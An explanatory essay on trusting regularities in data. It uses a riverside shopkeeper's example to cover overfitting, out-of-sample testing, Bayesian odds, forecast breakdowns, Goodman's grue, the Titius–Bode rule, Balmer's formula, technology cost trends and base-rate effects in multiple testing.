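# Finding patterns with and without a theory, and recognising when a pattern has broken down

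## Patterns, mechanisms and breakdowns: the basic ideas

People who forecast the weather, elections or share prices work from patterns in past data. These patterns can stop working whether or not they come with an explanation. Statisticians and philosophers of science have long asked how much to trust a pattern based on its record, how much an explanation should add to that trust, and how to tell a pattern that has ended from a short run of bad luck. They use few specialist terms, and one invented example can introduce most of them.

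The owner of a riverside shop writes down her takings each week and, out of curiosity, the height of the river. After some months she notices that she takes more money in weeks when the river is high. This is a *regularity*, a relation that has held in the data so far, whether or not anyone can explain it. It may not hold next week. Her records fit the rule "takings rise with the river", but they fit the rule "takings rise with the river until the first of March and then stop doing so" equally well, and no data from before March can separate the two. Philosophers know this as a form of the problem of induction. Almost anyone would bet on the simpler rule, probably rightly, but they need a reason other than its fit to the data.

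The pattern might come from a mechanism. Suppose a gravel bar lies just downstream. Only the smallest pleasure boats clear it at low water, but each extra foot of water lets larger ones through, and their crews moor by the shop and buy provisions. A *mechanism* is a proposed account of what causes a regularity, and we can use it to work out the conditions under which the regularity should hold. Here the pattern should disappear in winter, when the boats stay in their yards, and should end if a marina selling provisions opens below the bar.

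The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) gives a more general definition that many philosophers now share. It defines a mechanism as parts whose organised activities and interactions are responsible for some phenomenon. These philosophers deliberately leave out regularity so that the definition covers mechanisms that work only once or occasionally. A pattern may therefore be unreliable even when its causes have been correctly explained. A plausible explanation can also be wrong. For example, rain might both raise the river and drive walkers indoors to shop. The boats would then be irrelevant, and the pattern should continue through the winter.

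### Two ways to search

The owner discovered by accident that the river tracked her takings. If she had been looking for such a pattern, she could have searched in two ways.

In a *purely empirical search* she judges patterns only by how well they fit the data, whether or not they make causal sense. She downloads two hundred weekly series (river heights, pollen counts, copper prices, football attendances) and keeps the one that moves most closely with her takings. In a *theory-constrained search* she considers only patterns that a stated mechanism or background theory allows. She might start from the claim that takings depend on how many people pass the door, then examine only things that could change that number, such as the river, road closures and school holidays.

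The same contrast appears in arguments about large datasets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Research and Big Data* contrasts data-driven inquiry, in which researchers start from the data without theoretical preconceptions, with inquiry that starts from a hypothesis and tests it. Enthusiasts for data-driven inquiry have announced "the end of theory". In practice, most searches fall between the two, since even choosing which two hundred series to download reflects some idea of what might matter.

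The wide search can turn up a relation that nobody would have thought to look for, but among two hundred unrelated series a few will track the takings closely by luck, a problem statisticians call multiple testing. The narrow search produces fewer chance matches, but it misses anything the theory leaves out, and if the theory is wrong, she will be checking the wrong series.

### Fitting is easier than predicting

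Luck can get into a pattern even after the owner has settled on the river, because she still has to choose the shape of the relation. Say she has five weeks of records:

| River height (feet) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takings | $1,200 | $1,300 | $1,700 | $1,600 | $2,000 |

The best-fitting straight line starts at $990 and rises by $190 for each foot of water. It misses every point, by as much as $150. She can fit all five points exactly with a curve that uses powers of the river height up to the fourth, which has five adjustable coefficients. The exact fit is no achievement because, as *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) points out, a polynomial of high enough degree can fit any set of points perfectly, provided that no two share the same horizontal position.

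In the sixth week the river reaches 6 feet. The line forecasts takings of $2,130 and the curve forecasts $5,700. If the shop then takes $2,200, the line is out by $70 and the curve by $3,500. The curve also behaves oddly within the range of the records, giving about $1,090 at 1.5 feet, which is less than the shop took at either 1 foot or 2 feet. To pass through every point, the curve had to bend to match whatever happened to raise or lower takings in those particular weeks. This is *overfitting*, which means fitting the accidents of a sample along with the lasting relation, so that predictions of new data get worse.

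A complicated curve can predict badly even when the relation it is fitted to is just as complicated. Mehta, Wang and colleagues (2018) demonstrate this in *A high-bias, low-variance introduction to Machine Learning for physicists*. They generated 100 noisy points, once from a straight line and once from a tenth-order polynomial, and fitted each set with a straight line, a third-order polynomial and a tenth-order polynomial. They then tested the fits on 20 new points, some of them slightly beyond the original range. The tenth-order fit was the closest to the original data but the worst at predicting the new points, even when a tenth-order polynomial had generated the data. With only 100 points, the noise obscured the detail that the extra coefficients were there to capture. With 10,000 points, the tenth-order fit predicted best across the original range, but its accuracy fell quickly a little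 outside it.

But flexibility is not a fault in itself. In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) fitted three polynomials to each of three problems, with varying amounts of data: a second-order one, a fifteenth-order one, and a fifteenth-order one with a penalty that grew with the power of each term. The penalised version used high powers only where they were needed to fit the data, and it matched or beat the others at every sample size. The shopkeeper's curve went wrong because she gave it complete freedom without favouring simple shapes.

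She cannot detect any of this from the fit, which only improves as she adds terms. She needs an *out-of-sample* test, meaning a test on data that played no part in finding or fitting the pattern. Mehta and colleagues describe the usual method, which is to divide the data at random before doing anything else, fit on the larger part (90 per cent, say) and measure the error on the rest. If the owner picks the river out of two hundred series using all her records and only then sets some weeks aside, she has already used those weeks to choose the river. A milder version of this problem arises if she tries several rules on the held-out weeks and keeps the best one. She should then expect it to do slightly worse in use than it did in the test.

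Keeping the test data out of the search for a pattern can be hard. Researchers who test language models as forecasters often ask them about past events and restrict their searches to earlier dates. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) documents how knowledge of the outcome can still reach the model. One supposedly date-restricted search returned an article on the mechanics of the Electoral College, which was relevant to the question only because of what happened on 6 January 2021. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) examines a similar problem with models that read central-bank statements for economic forecasters, since most of those models learned from text written after the period in question. Forecast accuracy was a poor way to detect the problem, because the apparent advantage was a few per cent of the forecast error and, with so few data points, the comparison could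 reliably detect only differences of about 9 to 13 per cent. It is safer for the shopkeeper to write down next week's forecast and wait for the result.

### Weighing the evidence

When the new weeks come in, how far should they move her? Bayes' theorem answers this, and it is easiest to use in terms of odds. The odds of a hypothesis against its rival are the probability of the one divided by the probability of the other. Orloff and Bloom (2022), in *Bayesian Updating*, state the rule that connects the odds before and after seeing some evidence:

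posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The *prior* is the probability a person gives a hypothesis before considering the data, and the prior odds are the ratio of two hypotheses' priors. The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under the other.

Suppose the river was the best match in the search through two hundred series. Because a search that large can easily produce a match by chance, the owner puts the odds that the pattern is real at 1 to 20. She expects takings and the river to move in the same direction in 80 per cent of weeks if the pattern is real, and in 50 per cent if it is an accident. Over the next five weeks they move together every time. The probability of that is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, if the pattern is real, and 0.5⁵, or about 0.031, if it is not. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 10.5, and the posterior odds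 are 10.5 ÷ 20, or roughly 1 to 2, which is a probability of about 34 per cent. The five weeks have made the pattern much more likely to be real, but it is still probably an accident. Had she started from even odds, perhaps because she already knew about the boats, the same five weeks would have raised the probability to 91 per cent.

The multiplication assumes that the weeks are independent under each hypothesis. If an outside event linked the results of several weeks, the five hits would be weaker evidence than five independent ones. The 80 per cent figure is also a guess. Still, to do the calculation she has to state how often a real pattern should fail, and she will need that figure when the pattern fails.

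### What a failed forecast can mean

One spring week the gauge reads 5 feet. The line predicts takings of $1,940, but the shop takes $1,300. Three different things may have happened.

It may be an ordinary miss. Other things besides the river affect takings, and that weekend a festival in the next town drew the crews away. In that case the relation still holds, and she should not change her rule.

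The pattern may also never have been real. The river may have come out best in the search by luck, and nothing in the town may have changed. In that case she should drop the rule and put less trust in anything else the same search turned up.

The pattern may also have been real but stopped when the marina opened in March and the crews began stocking up there. A lasting change in the process that produces the data, one that ends the old pattern, is called a *regime shift*, or a structural break in economics. Her old records are still accurate about the years before the marina, but she needs a new rule fitted to the weeks since it opened.

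A single bad week looks the same in all three cases, so it helps to look at when the misses began. An accidental pattern should do badly as soon as she applies it to new data. A real pattern that has stopped should have forecast new weeks well for a time, then gone wrong from some date onward, ideally one on which something relevant happened. Ordinary misses should come at about the rate she expected and should not cluster. Statistical tests for a break quantify this last comparison.

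Economists have a similar measure. In *Detecting and Predicting Forecast Breakdowns*, Giacomini and Rossi (2005) score the error of each new forecast, for example by squaring it, and subtract the average score on the data used to fit the model. These "surprise losses" should average close to zero if the model is reliable. If their average is significantly above zero, there has been a forecast breakdown. They found some evidence of a breakdown in the Phillips curve, which forecasters use to predict American inflation from unemployment, and linked it to the volatility of inflation and to changes in how the Federal Reserve set policy.

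A breakdown in this sense does not show which explanation is right. It can come from overfitting, a change in the relation itself, or simply more noise. If the weather turns more erratic, for example, the shop's takings may scatter more widely around a line that is still correct. *Structural Breaks in Time Series* (2018) warns for this reason that a detected failure does not necessarily mean the forecaster should abandon the model. A relation can also change without forecasts getting noticeably worse. Rossi (2019), in *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities*, concludes that breaks in a model's parameters are neither necessary nor sufficient for its forecasting performance to change.

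How much a real break worsens forecasts depends partly on how the forecaster uses past data. *SynForecast* (2026) reports a test on artificial monthly series, each in two versions that were identical except for one sudden, permanent jump in level. A method that repeats the value from a year earlier became less accurate only if the jump fell within the last year. A neural network that uses only the latest 18 months became much less accurate when the jump fell within that window, but older jumps had almost no effect. A method that fits the whole history became slightly less accurate with any jump six or more months back. The test changed only the level of the series. For the shopkeeper, whose relation has itself disappeared, waiting for old data to drop out of the calculation could mean many months of bad forecasts.

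Her situation leaves four questions, and they arise in much the same form in astronomy, medicine or finance:

1. When should she rely on the river if she has no idea why it matters?
2. What does knowing about the boats add, both to the search for a pattern and to her confidence in it?
3. How can she test the story about the boats, other than by pointing to the pattern she invented it to explain?
4. How many bad weeks, or what news from downstream, should make her give the pattern up?

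## When an unexplained regularity deserves trust

If the shopkeeper has never heard of the gravel bar, she has only one argument for next week's forecast: takings have always risen with the river, so they will again. It sounds like a single step, but it needs at least four premises:

1. The relation held in the cases on record, and nobody picked those cases, or dropped exceptions, to make it hold.
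2. It held for a reason and not by luck.
3. That reason will still operate in the next case.
4. The reason supports the relation as she has stated it, and not some other relation that fits the same records.

Her notebook is evidence for the first two, but it can't establish that the reason will persist. She might reply that patterns in her trade have usually continued, but that is the same argument applied to patterns instead of weeks. David Hume raised this objection in the eighteenth century, and philosophers still disagree about whether anyone has answered it. A forecaster only needs to tell better bets from worse ones.

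### Green emeralds and grue emeralds

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman showed in the 1940s and 1950s how much depends on the fourth premise. He called a thing "grue" if someone observes it before a chosen future date, say 1 January 2036, and it is green, or if nobody observes it before then and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so there is as much evidence for "all emeralds are grue" as for "all emeralds are green". Yet if all emeralds are green, the first one that a miner digs up in 2036 will be green, and if all emeralds are grue, it will be blue. No emerald has to change colour for this, because the two rules disagree only about emeralds that nobody observes before that date. The shopkeeper's alternative rule, on which takings rise with the river until the first of March, has the same structure.

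Most people first object that "grue" is illegitimate because its definition mentions a date. Goodman replied that this depends on the language we start from. Suppose "bleen" describes things observed before 2036 that are blue and all other things that are green. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if first observed before 2036, and bleen otherwise", so for them "green" would be the word that mentions a date. The British philosopher Richard Swinburne pointed out that we can tell whether a stone is green by looking at it, but to tell whether it is grue we also need to know the date. He concluded that when the two conflict, we should project the property we can check without knowing the date. This rule does pick out green, though it is not obvious why the properties that are easy for us to check should be the ones that continue to hold.

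Goodman's own answer was *entrenchment*. People have often projected "green" successfully, and nobody has ever projected "grue", so we should prefer "green". The usual objection is that entrenchment is a fact about the history of human speech. It describes which patterns we extend, but gives no reason to expect emeralds to fit our vocabulary. W. V. Quine suggested that natural selection gives a reason, because creatures whose sense of similarity led them to bad inductions tended to die out. That may justify our inductions about the colour of fruit, but it is hard to see how it justifies those about the wavelengths of hydrogen.

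Entrenchment also has a practical limit, because it excludes grue but doesn't help with the doubtful regularities that forecasters meet, which use ordinary words. The two rules below, one from astronomy and one from physics, relate distances and wavelengths to powers of whole numbers, and one was far more trustworthy than the other.

### Facts about the subject

John Norton, a philosopher of science, thinks it is a mistake to look for a universal rule of induction. He thinks facts about the particular subject justify each inference. A chemist who melts a few samples of the element bismuth at 271°C may conclude that all bismuth melts at that temperature, because samples of an element generally share their physical properties. An argument of the same form fails for wax, because "wax" covers many different mixtures. Emeralds are green because of traces of chromium or vanadium in the crystal,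 which absorb the same light whatever the date, so the chemistry justifies inferring "green" and not "grue".

Norton extends this to the preference for simple patterns in *Simplicity in Model Selection*, a chapter of his book *The Material Theory of Induction*. A bus arrives at 11:58, 12:04 and 12:02 on successive days. The hypothesis that it will cycle through those three times for ever fits perfectly, but everyone prefers the hypothesis that it comes at about noon. Norton argues that simplicity in such cases stands in for background facts, which here would include what we know about timetables and traffic.

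Norton's main example is the Akaike Information Criterion, a formula statisticians use to choose between models of different complexity. It scores a model by the logarithm of the probability that the best-fitting version gives to the data, minus the number of adjustable parameters. Norton points out that the derivation assumes that the true process is in the family under test and that the data are plentiful. It doesn't assume that nature is simple, even though the formula looks like a mathematical proof that simpler is better. The subtraction corrects for the amount of overfitting expected under those conditions.

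In his toy example, three points lie on the line y = x, but many cubic curves also pass through them. He scores each family of curves by the number of points it hits minus its number of parameters, so the straight line gets 3 − 2 = 1 and the cubic gets 3 − 4 = −1. A score of zero or more means that the points single out one curve from the family. But if the true curve is a cubic, the line is wrong despite its good score.

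One objection to Norton is that people learned the background facts by induction too. Chemists know that samples of an element melt alike because earlier samples did. Norton accepts this and says that inductions support each other, with none serving as the foundation for the rest. A critic can answer that a set of false beliefs might support each other too. A second worry, closer to the shopkeeper's problem, is that if facts about the subject justify an induction, extending an unexplained pattern seems unjustified. But a person can know relevant facts without knowing the mechanism. In 1885 nobody could explain why hydrogen glows at particular wavelengths, but physicists knew that it glowed at the same ones in every laboratory. That gave them good reason to expect a rule about those wavelengths to hold for the next tube of gas.

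### The Titius–Bode rule

In 1766 Johann Daniel Titius, a professor at Wittenberg, inserted a rule for the planets' distances from the Sun into his translation of someone else's book. Johann Elert Bode popularised it in 1772. In modern notation it is

r = 0.4 + 0.3 × 2ⁿ

where r is the distance in astronomical units (AU, the distance from the Earth to the Sun), and n is 0 for Venus, 1 for the Earth, 2 for Mars and so on. Mercury gets n = −∞, which removes the second term.

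| Body | Rule (AU) | Actual (AU) | Known in 1766? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.4 | 0.39 | yes |
| Venus | 0.7 | 0.72 | yes |
| Earth | 1.0 | 1.00 | yes |
| Mars | 1.6 | 1.52 | yes |
| Ceres | 2.8 | 2.77 | no |
| Jupiter | 5.2 | 5.20 | yes |
| Saturn | 10.0 | 9.58 | yes |
| Uranus | 19.6 | 19.2 | no |
| Neptune | 38.8 | 30.1 | no |

William Herschel discovered Uranus in 1781, within 2 per cent of the next distance in the series. Bode then urged astronomers to look for a planet in the gap between Mars and Jupiter, and in 1801 Giuseppe Piazzi found Ceres there, the largest body in what turned out to be a belt of asteroids. The rule seemed secure until 1846, when astronomers used Neptune's pull on Uranus to locate Neptune and found it almost 9 AU closer to the Sun than the rule predicted.

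*Mendeléeff, Bode, and precognition*, a statistician's essay, discounts the rule's hits on Mercury, Venus and the Earth because their distances fix the numbers 0.4 and 0.3, but counts Jupiter as a striking extrapolation. That is generous, because Titius and Bode already knew the distances of all six planets out to Saturn when they settled on the rule, and they also chose the doubling, the special treatment of Mercury and the empty place. Six planets minus three numbers and two exceptions gives a Norton-style score of one, even if we count a 5 per cent error as a hit. Uranus is better evidence because nobody had used it to devise the rule. If the next planet could have been anywhere between 12 and 40 AU, with equal chances on a logarithmic scale, the probability of so close a hit by chance was about 1 in 30.

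The essay also reports that its author and a colleague tried to fit a rule of this form to other short sequences. Several fitted very well, but the gestation periods of ten mammals did so only after the pair left out the whale and the elephant.

*Fitting random stable solar systems to Titius-Bode laws* (Hayes and Tremaine, 1997) recounts how two statisticians tried to settle whether the planetary fit was luck. In 1969 Jack Good compared Bode's rule with the hypothesis that planets are scattered evenly on a logarithmic scale. He left out Mercury, Neptune and Pluto, guessed that a factor of 5 was a fair penalty for this, and found a likelihood ratio of between 300 and 700 in favour of a real law. Bradley Efron, who described the exercise as fitting "a three-parameter curve of uncertain form to ten points with three exceptions", objected in 1971 that Good had picked too weak a rival hypothesis.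 The gaps between planets widen with distance from the Sun in every case but the last, and if we take widening gaps for granted, a good fit to Bode's rule is not very surprising. When Efron used widening gaps as the rival hypothesis, he got a ratio of only 8 to 5.

So the same planets gave overwhelming evidence or almost none, depending on what counted as "chance". Hayes and Tremaine thought Efron's rival was arbitrary as well, since no physical theory requires the gaps to widen, and tried to derive a better one from mechanics. Planets that orbit too close together disturb each other until the system falls apart, so Hayes and Tremaine generated random systems of nine planets, discarded those with neighbours too close together, and fitted Bode-like rules to the rest. With no minimum spacing, the real Solar System fitted several times better than the average random one. As they increased the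 minimum spacing, most of that advantage disappeared.

The zone that a planet disturbs grows in proportion to its distance from the star, so if planets fill the available room, each orbit will be roughly a constant multiple of the one before it. When Hayes and Tremaine also allowed every system one gap and up to three ignored planets, the Solar System again fitted at least ten times better than the random average. They attributed this to the exceptions, which earlier astronomers had chosen to suit the Solar System.

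This is a realistic version of Goodman's problem. The same distances support both "planets are spaced roughly geometrically" and "planets follow 0.4 + 0.3 × 2ⁿ". Orbital stability gives some reason to extend the first claim to other stars, but no reason to extend the second.

#### Planets around other stars

Planets around other stars allow an out-of-sample test that Bode could not run. Timothy Bovaird and Charles Lineweaver used a looser version of the rule, in which each star has its own starting value and its own constant ratio between the periods of neighbouring planets. In *Exoplanet Predictions Based on the Generalised Titius-Bode Relation* (2013), they predicted 141 undiscovered planets in 68 systems. In *Testing the Titius-Bode law predictions for Kepler multi-planet systems* (2014), Huang and Bakos searched for 97 of these planets in 56 systems, using data from the Kepler space telescope,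 and found five.

Kepler could detect a planet only if it crossed in front of its star and was large enough to dim it measurably, so finding five of the 97 predicted planets is not as bad as it sounds. Huang and Bakos estimated that they should have detected about 15 if all the predicted planets existed, and at least about 12 under less favourable assumptions about how the orbits tilt. Assuming that small planets are more common lowered the expected number to about 10. The missing planets could be smaller still, so the search did not refute the rule outright. But the rule failed worst where it should have been most useful. In eight systems that already looked full but did not fit the rule well, Bovaird and Lineweaver had proposed 12 extra planets to improve the fit, plus one beyond the outermost known planet in each system. Huang and Bakos found none of these 20. They also found one planet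 that nobody had predicted, and it made its system fit the rule much worse.

Since then, astronomers have made many more predictions. *Using the Inclinations of Kepler Systems to Prioritize New Titius-Bode-Based Exoplanet Predictions* (Bovaird, Lineweaver and Jacobsen, 2014) lists 228 and picks out 77 with an expected detection rate of about 15 per cent. *exoplanets prediction in multiplanetary systems* (Mousavi-Sadr and Gozaliasl, 2021) adds 426. These predictions will not count as evidence until further searches test them.

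Lara, Cordero-Tercero and Allen (2020), in *The reliability of the Titius-Bode relation*, used known planets instead. They fitted four planets in each of 27 systems, allowed empty places, and checked whether the remaining planets fell where the fit predicted. They counted 21 systems as successes, but they accepted errors of up to 32 per cent in a predicted period. Whenever neighbouring places differ in period by less than a factor of about 1.94, bands that wide overlap, and a planet anywhere in the series will land in one. The test was still somewhat informative, because the empty places also had to stay the same as Lara and colleagues added planets to the fit, the average error was about 10 per cent, and systems with random periods failed more often than they passed.

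A high score for fit can mislead here too. In *Exponential distance relation (aka Titius-Bode rule) in extra solar planetary systems*, Krommydas and Scardigli (2023) fitted the relation to 32 systems, with an average R² of 0.966, where 1 is a perfect fit. They also fitted it to 4,000 systems of random numbers, with an average of 0.905. Any list sorted from smallest to largest rises steadily, so a rising line will fit it well. The real systems fit better, but the random ones included unstable systems of the sort that Hayes and Tremaine excluded. Krommydas and Scardigli also made seven definite predictions, one for each badly fitting system, such as a planet with a period of 56 days around the star Kepler-186. Finding the predicted planets would be better evidence for the relation than any value of R².

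The astronomer Alan Boss calls the Solar System's fit a coincidence. Boss (2006) noted that *Icarus*, a leading journal of planetary science, no longer accepted papers claiming to explain the fit.

### Balmer's formula

In 1885 Johann Balmer, a Swiss schoolteacher, did something that looked just as much like numerology. Hydrogen gas in a discharge tube glows at a few sharp wavelengths, and physicists had measured four of them in visible light. Balmer looked for simple fractions connecting the four numbers and arrived at

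λ = 3645.6 × n² / (n² − 4)

where λ is the wavelength in ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) and n is 3, 4, 5 or 6. The formula gives 6562.08, 4860.80, 4340.0 and 4101.3. Anders Ångström had measured 6562.10, 4860.74, 4340.1 and 4101.2. The largest discrepancy is about one part in 40,000.

Balmer had no idea why the formula worked. But it contained only one measured constant, and once one line had fixed that constant, the formula gave the other three to within a tiny fraction of a per cent, with only the choice of whole numbers left to adjust. It also implied a fifth line, at n = 7, with a wavelength of about 3970 ångströms, which Balmer did not then know about. A colleague in Basel told him that astronomers had already measured it, along with a series of ultraviolet lines in the light of white stars. These lines matched the formula for n = 7, 8, 9 and onward to within about one part in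 a thousand. The measurements already existed, so the formula had not strictly forecast them, but Balmer had not used them to find it, and they came from stars instead of glass tubes.

Real forecasts came from generalising the formula. Balmer suggested that the 4 in his formula, which is 2², might be one case among several. Replacing it with 3², and adjusting the constant to match, gives a set of lines in the infrared. In 1908 Friedrich Paschen found the first two at the predicted wavelengths. By then physicists had relied on the formula for more than twenty years without an explanation for it.

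Niels Bohr supplied an explanation in 1913. In his model, the electron in a hydrogen atom can have only certain energies, and the atom emits light when the electron drops from a higher level to a lower one. Balmer's lines come from drops that end at the second level. Bohr calculated the constant in Balmer's formula from Planck's constant and the electron's charge and mass. His result was within about 6 per cent of the measured value, which was as close as the measurements of those inputs then allowed.

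### The falling cost of technologies

Technology costs are a harder test than planets or atoms, which stay much the same for a very long time. Economists and engineers have known since the 1930s that many products get cheaper at a fairly steady rate, and they describe this in two main ways. Under *Wright's law*, the cost falls by a fixed percentage each time the number of units ever made doubles. Under a generalised *Moore's law*, it falls by a fixed percentage each year.

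Béla Nagy, Doyne Farmer and colleagues tested these and four other proposed laws in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), with data on 62 technologies. They used *hindcasting*, which means fitting a law to the data up to some past year, forecasting the later years and comparing the forecast with what happened. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. The two were hard to separate because production tended to grow exponentially, so a fixed fall per doubling was nearly equivalent to a fixed fall per year.

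In *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?* (2016), Farmer and François Lafond asked how large the forecast errors should be. They treated the logarithm of cost as a *random walk with drift*. Each year the logarithm changes by a constant amount, the drift, plus a random shock with variance σ². The shocks accumulate, so a bad year shifts the whole future path of costs away from the old trend line.

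A forecaster using this model estimates the drift by averaging the last m yearly changes, then extends it τ years ahead. Her forecast can go wrong in two ways:

- The next τ years bring τ new shocks. If they are independent, their variances add up to τσ².
- Her estimate of the drift contains the average of m past shocks, which has variance σ²/m. She multiplies that estimate by τ, and multiplying an error by τ multiplies its variance by τ². This adds τ²σ²/m.

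Past and future shocks are independent of each other, so the total variance of the forecast error is

σ² × (τ + τ²/m)

With 20 past changes and σ of 0.1 (shocks of roughly 10 per cent), a forecast five years ahead has a standard error of 0.25 on the logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 1.3 in cost. Twenty years ahead, the factor is about 1.9. With only five past changes, the twenty-year factor rises to 2.7. The second term exceeds the first when the horizon is longer than the record, which is a decent argument against making thirty-year forecasts from ten years of data.

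When Farmer and Lafond tested forecasts against past data for 53 technologies, the errors grew with the forecast horizon much as the model implied, once they allowed for shocks correlated from one year to the next. After rescaling, errors for very different products followed roughly the same distribution. A forecaster can therefore attach a realistic error band to a trend she cannot explain. But Farmer and Lafond included only technologies whose costs had clearly been falling, so their result on how well an established fall continues doesn't show how often a new product will get cheaper.

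The econometrician Peter Phillips is more pessimistic about trends in general. In *The Mysteries of Trend* (2010), he writes that a smooth line drawn through a randomly wandering series gives a misleading view of where it is heading, and that trending data are much harder to forecast even when the form of the trend is known. The random walk model avoids the first problem because each forecast starts from the latest cost rather than from a fitted line. But the formula treats the drift as constant, so its error bands leave out the risk that a regime shift will change it.

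That risk has since materialised, mostly as costs falling faster than forecast. Jing Meng and colleagues (2021) compared forecasts for six energy technologies with the costs observed in 2019. Forecasts based on Wright's and Moore's laws were more accurate overall than those of experts, but both underestimated progress for almost every technology. Solar power is the best-known case. Rupert Way and colleagues (2022) collected thousands of projections from the large energy-economy models used to inform climate policy. The projected fall in solar costs between 2010 and 2020 averaged 2.6 per cent a year and never exceeded 6 per cent. The actual fall was about 15 per cent a year. The models contained far more theory than a trend line does, but extending the earlier fall of roughly 10 per cent a year would have given a more accurate forecast.

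### What separates the three cases

| | Titius–Bode | Balmer | Technology costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free choices | three numbers, a gap and an exception for Mercury | one constant and a choice of whole numbers | a rate and a scatter for each technology |
| First fitted to | 6 planets | 4 lines | a separate record for each technology |
| Precision | about 5% | about 1 part in 40,000 | a stated band that widens with time |
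| Range of conditions | one star; new numbers needed for others | laboratory gases and stars | dozens of industries over decades |
| New cases | two hits and a bad miss; 5 of 97 exoplanets | ultraviolet lines, then infrared ones | good hindcasts; later falls were often faster |

All three began with somebody looking for a pattern in numbers, so the search alone does not discredit any of them. The amount of searching has to be weighed against how closely the result fits. Astronomers had been hunting for a law of planetary distances since Kepler, who tried nesting the five regular solids inside one another. With that many attempts, somebody was likely to find a rule that matched six distances to within 5 per cent. A comparable search through simple fractions could hardly have matched four wavelengths to one part in 40,000 by luck. The six technology laws mostly came from earlier writers, so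 Nagy and colleagues had little room to tailor them to the data.

Precision also makes later tests more informative. A rule with wide tolerances will produce matches whether or not it is true, as in the test by Lara and colleagues, while each new spectral line could easily have contradicted Balmer's formula. The cost trends are far less precise, but they come with a stated error band, so a forecaster can check whether outcomes fall inside it as often as they should.

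The number of different conditions matters more than the number of observations. Another thousand measurements of the same four lines in the same tube would have added little to Balmer's case, whereas a few lines from a star added a lot. Varied conditions also support the third premise, that the reason for the pattern will still operate, because a relation that has held through many changes of circumstance is less likely to depend on a circumstance that is about to change. A long record and a close fit are weaker guarantees, as a formula for world population published in 1960 illustrates.

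A record of forecasts is the best evidence that an unexplained regularity can be trusted, but it has to include the misses. Bode's rule looks like one of the great successes of astronomy if we count Uranus and Ceres but leave out Neptune, which is much closer to the Sun than the rule predicts.

### When an explanation arrives

The researcher Stuart Armstrong has argued that a bare trend should be trusted only until a good explanatory model can replace it. He is criticising the *outside view*, the practice of forecasting a case from the record of similar cases without looking at its inner workings. The outside view helps correct known human biases. For example, people usually underestimate how long a project will take, and they do better if they check how long similar projects took. But people can argue endlessly about which cases count as similar. Armstrong calls this "reference class tennis"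 and says it stops once somebody understands what produces the pattern.

He illustrates this with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Without an explanation, the law suggests that any official target will go wrong. We can identify the exceptions because we know why targets fail. If a ministry rewards schools for test scores, schools can raise the scores without teaching the children more. But a central bank can target national output fairly safely, because no single shoe factory gains anything by falsifying its sales to move the national total.

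Armstrong thinks some unexplained trends deserve trust. Moore's law for computer chips did, he thinks, because it lasted for decades and survived several changes of technology, so some explanation probably existed even if nobody had found it. He is much more sceptical of grand curves that join the evolution of the human brain, the invention of farming and the industrial revolution, because they rest on very few points, chosen by the people who drew the curves, and because each event already has a decent explanation of its own. The last reason is open to dispute, since events with separate local causes can also share a general one, such as the speed at which new ideas spread. The shortage of data points is the more serious problem.

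Hydrogen supports Armstrong about as well as any case could. In the 1890s astronomers found a series of lines in a star's spectrum that fitted Balmer's formula only if n could take half-integer values, and assigned them to hydrogen. Anyone working from the formula alone could have accepted this as a small extension. Bohr's model did not allow half-integers. It implied that the lines came from helium atoms that had lost an electron, and experiments with helium soon confirmed this.

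But a model can be plausible and still forecast badly. Norton remarks that the Greek myth of Demeter and Persephone correctly predicted the return of spring every year. The energy-economy models were far more sophisticated, yet they predicted solar costs less accurately than a trend line would have. People who underestimate their own projects also have a detailed model of the work, but it has gaps, which is why they need the outside view. So it seems sensible to keep the bare trend as a check until the explanation has predicted new data better than the trend does.

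Sometimes a regularity with an explanation and one without will forecast equally well for years. Wright's law has a mechanism of sorts, since manufacturers learn by making things, and Moore's law does not. In the hindcasts this made little difference because production was growing steadily, but the two laws give different forecasts if production suddenly speeds up or stops. A manufacturer who expects orders to triple next year therefore has a reason to prefer Wright's law, and she could not have found that reason by comparing how well the two laws fitted past data.

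## Prior probabilities and the number of patterns searched

The shopkeeper put the odds that the river really affects her takings at 1 to 20 because she had picked it out of two hundred series. If she had tested only the river, she would have been much more confident, even though her river records would have been the same. It isn't obvious why the other 199 series should matter.

### Ten thousand candidates

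Suppose an analyst tests 10,000 candidate patterns, of which 1 per cent are real. Her test has a threshold of 5 per cent, so a pattern that is not real has a 5 per cent chance of passing. The test's *power*, the chance that a real pattern passes, is 80 per cent.

Of the 100 real patterns, 80 pass, as do 495 of the 9,900 accidental ones. Only 80 of her 575 finds, or about 14 per cent, are real.

The 5 per cent threshold is the chance that an accidental pattern passes. She needs the chance that a passing pattern is accidental, which also depends on how rare real patterns were to begin with. Ignoring that rarity is known as the base-rate fallacy, and it would lead many people to expect 95 per cent of passing patterns to be real. Autzen (2022), in *Is the replication crisis a base-rate fallacy?*, uses the same figures to explain the philosopher Alexander Bird's view that the fallacy is why failed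 replications in medicine have surprised people.

The analyst could start with better candidates or set a stricter test:

| | Real candidates | Threshold | Power | Real finds | False finds | Share of finds that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original search | 1% | 5% | 80% | 80 | 495 | 14% |
| Better candidates | 20% | 5% | 80% | 1,600 | 400 | 80% |
| Stricter test | 1% | 0.1% | 50% | 50 | about 10 | 83% |

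Power falls in the last row because some real patterns are too weak to pass the stricter test. A better prior and a stricter threshold improve her finds by about the same amount, so either can substitute for the other. But the stricter test misses half of the real patterns, and choosing better candidates takes knowledge she may not have.

If p is the share of candidates that are real, w the power and α the threshold, then

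share of finds that are real = pw / (pw + (1 − p)α)

The same formula is easier to read in odds:

odds that a find is real = p/(1 − p) × w/α

This is Bayes' theorem again, with w/α as the likelihood ratio. The original search has prior odds of 1 to 99 and a likelihood ratio of 16, which gives posterior odds of about 0.16. The better candidates raise the prior odds about 25-fold, to 1 to 4. The stricter test raises the likelihood ratio about 31-fold, to 500.

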